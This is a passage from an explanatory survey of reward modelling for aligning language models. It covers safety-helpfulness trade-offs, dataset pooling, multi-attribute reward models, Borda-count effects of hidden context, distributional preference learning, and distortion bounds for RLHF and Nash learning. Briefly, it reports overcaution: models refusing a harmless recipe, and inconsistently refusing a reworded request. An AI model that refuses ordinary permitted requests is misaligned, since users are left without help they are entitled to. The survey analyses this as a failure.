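At any moment, though, λ is the same for every prompt, so this is still a weighted sum and can't pick both *B* and *C*. The limit also applies only on average. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods have replaced the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its reply.

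For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplied the two scores (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A clearly unsafe reply scores 0 for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. In the example above, *B* beats *A* by 0.25 to 0.11 and *C* beats *D* by 0.54 to 0.49, without a threshold. The product also has no sudden jump at 0.15.

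Yuan and colleagues also changed what counts as helpful. A reply can score well if it does what the user asked, or if it clearly explains why the model won't and offers a safe alternative. This rewards the model for the kind of reply that was missing from Anthropic's 2022 data. OpenAI also changed its safety policy, so that it now judges whether the reply would materially help someone do harm, rather than mainly whether the request was allowed.

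They trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new method and one with OpenAI's earlier training on when to refuse, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer replies to dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in detail. On benign and malicious prompts, it was about as safe as the other model. Its safe replies were also more helpful. The two models were trained on different example replies as well as different rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from multiplying the scores.

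### Pooling five datasets

Anthropic's largest reward models performed well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) pooled five sets of comparisons: Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, summaries, answers based on web searches, and open-ended conversations with an assistant. Their reward models had between about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

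The smallest pooled model was less accurate on every dataset than a model of the same size trained on that dataset alone. At 7 billion parameters, pooling improved accuracy on summaries, web answers and open conversations. It still reduced accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two datasets that Bai and colleagues had found to conflict, but by less than in the smallest model. More capacity therefore removed most of the interference between datasets.

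Accuracy measures only how often the better reply gets the higher score. Zeng and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the size of the gap between the two replies' scores predicts people's choices. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a reward model's average confidence in a group is 90% but it is right only 75% of the time, the group's error is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by group size.

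Pooling usually made calibration worse, even where accuracy did not drop. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "over-rewarding", where the reward model gives some replies extreme scores. By contrast, Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models trained on both aims were slightly under-confident. Either error matters because policy training with a low β greatly magnifies small differences in reward.

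Zeng and colleagues' remedy, MORE, adjusts the weight of each dataset at every training step. In ordinary pooling, a dataset with ten times as many comparisons gets roughly ten times the weight. MORE instead computes how each dataset would change the last layer of the reward model, then chooses weights that sum to one and make the combined change as small as possible.

To see why this might help, suppose one dataset would change two of the model's parameters by (3, 1) and another would change them by (−1, 1). The two changes are opposite in sign for the first parameter and identical for the second. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the combined change is (0, 1), so the opposing changes cancel and the shared change remains.

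On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, MORE cut calibration error by 38% to 50% compared with ordinary pooling, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The team then used each reward model to pick the best of four replies from Alpaca, a small chat model, and trained Alpaca on the chosen replies. GPT-4 rated the model trained with MORE better in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the one trained with ordinary pooling better in 32% to 34%.

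Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that better calibration leads to better policies. But choosing the best of four replies depends only on their order, so better calibration can't change the choice unless the order changes too. The two reward models must have ranked some of Alpaca's replies differently, for whatever reason. MORE may also have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since cancelling a disagreement between datasets is one way of settling it. It made the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca better at predicting the helpful test replies but slightly worse at predicting the harmless ones.

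### Many attributes, weighted by prompt

No fixed weight could pick both *B* and *C*, but they answer different prompts, so the weight can change between them. A weighted sum would pick both if safety had 60% of the weight for the stain prompt and 40% for the tablets prompt. The reward model ArmoRM learns to change its weights in this way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it in two stages on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

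In the first stage, the model learned to predict ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, such as 0 to 4, 1 to 10 and true or false, so the team converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes from different datasets separate because the raters and guidelines differed. For example, 200 American annotators rated "helpfulness" in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated it in another.

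In the second stage, the team trained a small network, called a gate, to turn the prompt into 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. They trained it on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. Most attribute scores also rose with the length of the reply, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to remove the correlation.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench test, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It gained 4.4 points over the ordinary model on safety and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on easy chat. The two stages also added a lot of training data, so the architecture may not explain all of the improvement.

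Separate attributes make it easier to see why a reply scored well, and a developer can change the weights. But the gate gets its weights from pooled comparisons. If the people who made them disagreed about how much safety should count on medical questions, its weights will reflect a compromise that nobody chose. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) makes the choice more explicit by searching for the mixture of training data that best serves a stated set of priorities over five attributes, such as 96% on one and 1% on each of the others.

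Attribute ratings are also harder to collect than comparisons, and reward models trained only on ratings often perform less well. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs: a single score learned from comparisons and a set of attribute scores learned from ratings. They tested it on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, using a larger reward model as the judge. When they trained two separate reward models and averaged their scores to choose the best of many replies, the results were worse than with the single score alone, because the attribute model was weak. The shared network did better than both, and its single score alone did about as well as its two outputs combined.

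Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high single score guarantees a minimum *average* attribute score. One condition is that the attributes, taken together, tend to rise with people's overall preference. This condition is plausible for qualities like correctness and coherence, but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness on risky prompts. A good average can also hide a very bad score on one attribute, as *A*'s helpfulness hid the toxic gas.

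*reward-lens* (2026) looked inside ArmoRM and Skywork, a single-score reward model. In Skywork, the preference for one reply over another formed about 90% of the way through the network, whatever the attribute. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average and at much more varied depths. This fits a model that weighs attributes differently for each prompt, though the two models also had different training data. The score gap between replies was typically 4 to 10 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so ArmoRM would have almost no influence if the two scores were simply added.

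A fixed list of attributes can also leave out what a particular user cares about. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) criticises reward models like ArmoRM for needing extensive training for specific goals. It instead uses a language model to score whatever attributes the user names, guided by a few relevant examples.

### Labels, capacity and values

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the policy learned little about how to decline well. Labellers following different instructions can also give the same pair of replies opposite labels. No reward model can predict both labels unless something in the prompt shows which instructions applied. Red-teaming prompts often show this because they ask for something plainly harmful.

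Model capacity explains much of the rest. Larger reward models were better at separating the two kinds of conversation, and they lost less accuracy from pooling in experiments by both Anthropic and Zeng and colleagues. Refusing to give a recipe for Christmas Crack is also a failure of understanding, since hardly anyone would object to the recipe. These results weaken the case for using two reward models to improve accuracy, at least for large models.

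Some prompts would be difficult even for a perfect reader. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. A fireworks technician and someone planning an attack could send it in the same words. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered one version in full and refused another that sounded more suspicious, although both asked for the same information.

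A better reward model might estimate more accurately what share of senders mean harm, but it can't determine how much inconvenience to 999 harmless senders is worth accepting to stop one harmful one. Developers decide this when they set a threshold, a weight or a limit on average harm, or when they write the guidelines for labellers. Safe alternatives reduce the inconvenience, but developers still have to make the choice. GPT-5 responded to the same request by pointing to safety standards and offering to draft a checklist for suppliers, but the technician still wouldn't get the numbers they asked for.

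## What a single reward model does with disagreement

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's pooled labels doesn't have to set a threshold or a weight, but its scores still favour some preferences over others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which voting rule this training follows.

They start from hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. A labeller's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool labels anonymously. The instructions the labeller was following and any lapses of attention are usually hidden too. In their main example, the hidden context is customers' income. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the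 Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant to afford college lose a lot.

### Why the ranking is a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count. The proof concerns an ideal version of training on a single prompt:

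- There are unlimited labels, so the data show the true share of people who prefer each response to each other one.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison.
- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores the others have.
- The loss has a finite minimum. (It has none if, say, one response wins every comparison. A small penalty on large scores fixes this without affecting the result.)

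At the minimum, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. For response *A*, this means that

$$\operatorname*{average}_{c}\ \sigma\big(r(A) - r(c)\big) = \operatorname*{average}_{c}\ P(A \succ c),$$

where *c* runs over all the responses and each response ties with itself. The right-hand side is *A*'s Borda score, the average share of people who prefer *A* to another response. The left-hand side is the average share that the reward model predicts. Now write *f*(*t*) for the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*c*)). This function is the same for every response, and it rises with *t*. *A*'s Borda score is *f*(*r*(*A*)) and *B*'s is *f*(*r*(*B*)), so whichever has the higher Borda score also has the higher reward.

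Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. The equation means that training gets each response's average win rate right, but not necessarily the result of any particular comparison. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses *A*, *B*, *C* from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them *B*, *C*, *A*. Then *A* wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, *B* wins 70% and *C* wins 20%. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for *C*, 1.24 for *A* and 1.55 for *B*.

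| Comparison | Actual share | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *A* over *B* | 60% | 42% |
| *A* over *C* | 60% | 78% |
| *B* over *C* | 100% | 82% |

*B* gets the highest reward although 60% of people prefer *A* to *B*. No three scores can match all three pairwise preference shares, so the fitted scores overstate *A*'s lead over *C* and put *A* below *B*. After policy training with β = 0.1, a model that started by writing all three equally often would write *B* about 21 times as often as *A*.

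Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair can change which option wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several labels per pair and do this, treating the other labels as noise. The reward model then learns from data in which *A* beats both rivals every time, so it ranks *A* first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

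### Compromise or blandness

One argument for choosing *B* is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank *A* last. Borda count rewards widely acceptable responses, which seems fair when everyone gets the same answer. Critics object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. For example, a strange poem that most readers love and some hate may lose to a pleasant but forgettable one.

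Comparisons don't record how much people care, so it is hard to say who is right. Suppose *A* is worth 10 to the people who rank it first and 0 to everyone else, while *B* is worth 3 to everybody and *C* is worth 2. The average benefit of *A* is 6, twice that of *B*. If *A* is instead worth 4 to its supporters and −10 to everyone else, its average benefit falls to −1.6, and *B* is the better choice. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the labels are too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

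Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count replaces each person's benefit from a response with a percentile, the share of other responses that this person likes less. The Pell Grant information might be at the 99th percentile for a student who couldn't otherwise go to college, but a favourite joke might also be at the 99th percentile for another student. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which could be good or bad. The researchers point out that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

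The problem largely disappears if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Under mild conditions on that noise, the learned rewards rank responses by average benefit. The assumption of shared noise is plausible when tired labellers make random mistakes, but much less so when two groups want different things.

Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. In the example, people who prefer *A* could claim to like *C* better than *B*. If just over a third of them did so, *B* would win less than 60% of its comparisons and *A* would come first. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting. An ordinary contractor probably doesn't know this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

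### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score can't show whether people disagree about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a spread of scores for each one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, which describe a bell curve. The chance that *A* beats *B* is the chance that a random draw from *A*'s curve is higher than one from *B*'s:

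$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. Training then makes the observed labels as likely as possible. If some people love a response and others hate it, it may win about half its comparisons against strong and weak rivals alike. A wide curve fits that pattern better than a single score. A second version, categorical DPL, instead gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

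The formula treats the two scores as independent draws, although the same person judges both responses. The spread is therefore only an estimate of disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's benefit equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the benefit was either twice the number or nothing, with equal probability, so the average still equalled the number. Borda count scores these risky options low, giving one with an average benefit of 0.9 the same score as a safe one with a benefit of 0.4. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, while DPL correctly predicted wide spreads for the risky options.

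They then turned to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At first, the reward models could detect from the prompt which aim the labeller had in mind, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. To hide the labeller's aim, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

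| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell-curve DPL, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell-curve DPL, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

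The low quantile is the score that a response has a 1% chance of falling below. On a bell curve, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a harmful reply is very helpful but also dangerous, so its score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

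Both versions of DPL did worse than the ordinary model when the team scored replies by the mean, so predicting a spread didn't help by itself. Scored by the low quantile instead, categorical DPL rated the harmful reply higher in 25 of 187 cases, compared with 47 for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's, but switching from the mean to the low quantile didn't reduce it.

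Developers can also use DPL to detect conflict in the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 with both. The categorical version showed the same pattern at lower values.

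This is good evidence that DPL can detect an unrecorded conflict, though the team had made the conflict unusually hard to see. They didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so we don't know how well the protection would work when a policy is optimised for high scores.

Scoring by a low quantile is also a choice about whose objections matter. It gives something like a veto to anyone who strongly dislikes a response, which makes sense for instructions that could get someone killed but would worsen the bias towards blandness in poems. It could also penalise information about the Pell Grant, which a few people need and nobody hates. This is because a bell curve is symmetrical, so a model that widens the curve to allow for great benefits also predicts great harms.

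### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. If we removed *C* from the earlier example, *A* would beat *B* by 60% to 40%. Adding paraphrases of *A* can have a similar effect. Suppose we keep *C* and add three paraphrases, and nobody has a preference among the four versions of *A*. Each version then wins 54% of its comparisons and *B* wins 52%, so *A* overtakes *B* even though nobody's preferences have changed.

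Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training is sensitive to approximate clones, which are near-duplicate responses. This matters because language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. A robust method would give a response and its clone nearly the same reward, and adding the clone would barely change the rewards of other responses. Both differences should shrink as the clone gets closer to the original.

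Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A language model can turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in that space. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Each comparison then counts in the training loss in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

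Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this on a square map with sides of length 1. Three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, while the weights of the first and second responses fall to 0.34 and 0.24. In the same way, if the four versions of *A* shared the weight that *A* had alone, *B* would lead again.

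They proved that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's preferences change smoothly across the map. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward until the team added near-duplicates, when those about art overtook them. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues built this case to show the problem and say that it isn't evidence of how often clones cause trouble in practice.

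The guarantee also depends on how well the map represents similarity between responses. Two replies that recommend 10 and 100 milligrams of a drug may have almost the same embedding, although one is safe and the other is deadly. Preferences don't change smoothly there, so treating the replies as clones would be a serious mistake. A response unlike any other could also get a large weight just because no others are near it on the map. The developer has to decide what counts as similar, though they no longer have to remove near-duplicates by hand.

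### Ranking a pair against everyone's wishes

Despite its faults, Borda count ranks *B* above *C* whenever everyone prefers *B* to *C*. Anyone who prefers *C* to some third response also prefers *B* to it, so *B* does at least as well as *C* against every other response, and it also beats *C* directly. But this reasoning assumes that training can set each response's score separately. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, which allows it to score responses that nobody has judged.

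*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case of this sharing, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. This is roughly what happens when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a new final layer. The paper proves that with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a broad class of similar losses, the trained reward can reverse a preference that every labeller shares.

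In an invented example, four responses have scores for detail and simplicity. Two of the three labellers care only about detail, and the third cares only about simplicity.

| Response | Detail | Simplicity | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 110 | 0 | 0.87 |
| *X* | 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| *Y* | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| *Z* | 1 | 201 | −0.0006 |

All three labellers prefer *Z* to *Y* because *Z* is both more detailed and simpler. But when every labeller compares every pair, the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss are +0.24 per 100 points of detail and −0.30 per 100 points of simplicity, which puts *Z* just below *Y*.

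The negative weight comes mainly from *W* and *X*. *W* has only 10 more points of detail than *X*, but two thirds of the labels favour it. This can happen because each label records which response won but not by how much. To fit a two-to-one split, the model needs a reward gap of about 0.7. Getting that gap from detail alone would take a weight so large that *X*'s lead over *Y* would become far too big. Penalising simplicity fits these comparisons better. It ranks *Y* and *Z* in the wrong order, but they are so similar that this adds almost nothing to the loss.

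If each response had its own score, training could raise *Z*'s alone. With shared weights, training can raise *Z*'s score only by changing the weight on detail or simplicity, which worsens the fit on the other five pairs. A weighted sum could still have ranked everything correctly. One that counted only detail would match the majority's preference on every pair and put *Z* above *Y*, but it would predict the split votes less accurately, which the loss penalises.

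The reversal of *Y* and *Z* is tiny, but the same weights can cause a bigger reversal on new responses. For example, all three labellers would prefer a response with 110 points of detail and 200 points of simplicity over *X*, but its reward would be 0.26, compared with 0.54 for *X*.

### From linear rewards to real ones

A more flexible reward model can fix any particular example of this failure, but there will be a larger example on which it fails. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards. Their examples use more responses as the reward gets more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

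Modern reward models are deep transformers that usually learn their features along with the final layer. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks, and to transformers of a fixed design, but haven't proved it. The existing proofs show that bad examples exist, but not that they are common. Large groups of labellers are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, take the place of labellers. A reward model that failed in this way would give a higher reward to a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic.

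*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often linear rewards contradict the real preferences of groups. The data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each question, five people each ranked the same four AI-written statements. Across samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the majority ones.

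Their own method also produces a linear reward, but it penalises reversed pairs directly instead of predicting the vote shares. It reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of majority ones. This suggests that the loss caused most of the errors, since a weighted sum of the same features could get nearly all the pairs right. But the team counted reversals on the same comparisons they had used for fitting, and each reward had 768 adjustable weights, so we can't tell from these results which method would do better on new questions.

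Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. In the invented example, five of the six pairs trade detail against simplicity. The only pair that improves both has by far the smallest difference in features, so it has little influence on the fit. They proved that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even on unseen responses, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length. (At least two labellers must also want different things.)

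The developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before training. In the example, that alone would put *Z* back above *Y*. Rescaling isn't always enough, and the developer may also need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly. Perfectly even data still doesn't guarantee that the reward follows the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy aren't sure that it should, because if two groups want different things, a rise in one group's share from 49% to 51% would then switch the reward entirely from the other group's preferences to its own.

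## How much welfare a single reward can lose

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer reply *y* to reply *z*, while the other 40% strongly prefer *z*. On a scale from 0 to 1, each user in the first group gets a benefit of 0.1 from *y* and nothing from *z*, while each user in the second gets 0.9 from *z* and nothing from *y*. If everyone votes for the reply they prefer, *y* wins 60% to 40%. But the average benefit is 0.06 from *y* and 0.36 from *z*, so average welfare is 0.30 lower with *y* than with *z*.

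A reward model trained on these votes would score *y* higher, however many votes it had, because votes don't record how much people care.

Random variation in people's choices can make votes partly reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, picking *y* over *z* with probability σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where *u* is the benefit to that person and β measures how closely choices follow benefits. (This β is separate from the one that sets the weight of the KL penalty.) With β at 5, someone who prefers *y* by 0.1 picks it only 62% of the time, while someone who prefers *z* by 0.9 picks *z* 99% of the time. Now *y* gets only 38% of the votes, and *z* wins. Once β exceeds about 16, people who mildly prefer *y* pick it often enough for *y* to win again.

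### Distortion

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, measure this kind of loss by distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the measure to RLHF. Write *W*(π) for the welfare of a policy π, meaning the average benefit that a random user gets from its responses. The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

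where π_method is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. If there is a KL limit, the maximum covers only the policies within it, and the worst case also covers every starting model and every size of limit. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the welfare they could have had.

In the example, always writing *y* gives a ratio of 0.36 to 0.06, or 6. The ratio depends on where the scale starts. If everyone got an extra 0.1 from either reply, the loss would still be 0.30 but the ratio would fall to 2.9.

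If people always voted for the response they prefer, Borda count would have infinite distortion, because the first group's benefit from *y* could shrink to almost nothing without changing any votes. Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds by assuming that choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone and benefits between 0 and 1. They consider one prompt at a time and let the reward model give each response any score. In their main model, the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

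The bounds come from the shape of the logistic curve. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and it flattens as the difference in benefit grows. Between 0 and β its average slope is (σ(β) − ½)/β. Dividing the first slope by the second gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

This factor measures how much more a small benefit can sway the votes, per unit of benefit, than the largest possible benefit can. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a lower distortion when each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses.

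Their proof uses a population like this one, with β at 5. About 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from response *A* and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from *A* and 0.1 from every other response. The first group nearly always picks *A*, but the second has only a weak preference against it, so *A* wins exactly half its comparisons. All the other responses also tie with one another. The labels are therefore random, and no method can find *A* among thousands of responses except by luck. *A* would give a welfare of 0.20, but a random guess gives about 0.08, 2.5 times less.

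Without a KL limit, RLHF trains the model to always write the response with the highest Borda score. RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the optimal distortion, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the optimum.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
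| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That would put β at about 4.6 and the optimal factor at 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β is 5 and there are three responses, with these benefits:

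| Users | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*C* appears in the comparisons at least 200 times as often as *A* or *B*, so the reward model learns about *A* and *B* almost entirely from comparisons with *C*. *B* beats *C* 3.6% of the time, because a few users strongly prefer it, and *A* beats *C* 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore gives *B* a higher reward than *A*. This would be harmless if the policy could write *C*, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. But suppose the starting model writes *A* and *B* equally often and has a vanishingly small chance of writing *C*, so that the KL limit effectively rules *C* out. RLHF then favours *B*, which has a welfare of 0.03, over *A*, which has a welfare of 0.19. In a direct comparison, 71% of users would choose *A* over *B*, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

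In such examples, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. The distortion can be arbitrarily large if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together rather than independently. The same bounds apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Nash learning as a game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. It treats training as a game between two policies that each write a response to the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing alone. In practice, training often approximates one by having a policy play against itself.

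Both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss. People therefore prefer an equilibrium policy's responses at least half the time when comparing them with those of any other policy the KL limit allows.

Without a KL limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. When one response beats every other by a majority, the rule picks that response. In the earlier example, where 60% of people ranked the responses *A*, *B*, *C* and 40% ranked them *B*, *C*, *A*, it picks *A*, while Borda count picks *B*.

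The maximal lottery picks at random when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses *A*, *B*, *C*, 35% rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, and 25% rank them *C*, *A*, *B*. Then 65% prefer *A* to *B*, 75% prefer *B* to *C*, and 60% prefer *C* to *A*. No single score can match these majorities, because *A* would have to score above *B*, *B* above *C*, and *C* above *A*. A model trained with RLHF without a KL limit would always produce *B*. The maximal lottery picks *A* 50% of the time, *B* 20% and *C* 30%, and no response is preferred to a random draw from this mixture more than half the time. One person's preferences can also form a cycle, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, when different attributes decide different comparisons.

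Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has exactly the optimal distortion, with or without a KL limit and however the developer chooses the pairs. The proof is short. Write ℓ for the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and β. For any person and any two responses *x* and *y*,

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right).$$

Let *x* come from the Nash policy and *y* from the policy with the highest welfare that the KL limit allows. When we average over people and responses, the benefits on the right become the two policies' welfare, and the left side is at least zero because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So a quarter of the Nash policy's welfare is at least ℓ times the highest welfare within the KL limit. That highest welfare is therefore at most (1/4)/ℓ times the Nash policy's, which is the optimal factor.

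In the example with the KL limit, Nash learning would use the direct comparison between *A* and *B* and favour *A*. But its guarantee is for the worst case, and RLHF can do better in a particular population. If 60% of people barely prefer *A* to *B* and the rest strongly dislike *A*, always writing *B* may give higher welfare, but Nash learning would still favour *A* if people's choices were nearly noise-free. A policy that randomises its answers also suits poems better than medical questions, where users may want the same answer every time.

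### When the comparisons match the model

The exponential loss arose because *C* dominated the comparisons even though the starting model almost never wrote it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the loss. Haghtalab worked on both papers.

The analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before policy training. In its bounds, *B* limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. For a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to β*B*. If both responses in every comparison come from the starting model, the distortion is at most a constant times β. Nash learning's distortion also grows in proportion to β when β is large.

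Because *B* is a logarithm, it grows slowly. A response that is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as in the model's writing needs a *B* of about 7, and one a million times as common needs about 14. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse user preferences alone don't usually make RLHF fail.

This is a strong reply to the exponential bound, and developers can act on it by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses. That is harder for those who reuse public datasets, because other models wrote most of the responses in them. A smaller gap between the methods also remains even when the comparisons match the model. For large β, RLHF without clipping then has a worst-case distortion at least about twice that of Nash learning, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how much higher it could be. Neither method can avoid the loss from asking each person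 only once.

### The sign estimator

Stronger assumptions about the population make it possible to avoid that welfare loss. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single reward model and changes only its loss function.

They first work out how ordinary training treats strong preferences when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences between responses follow a bell curve, training learns an average of people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. A 50-50 choice has a variance of 0.25, while a choice that someone makes 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01. A unit of benefit therefore counts for less when it goes to someone with strong preferences.

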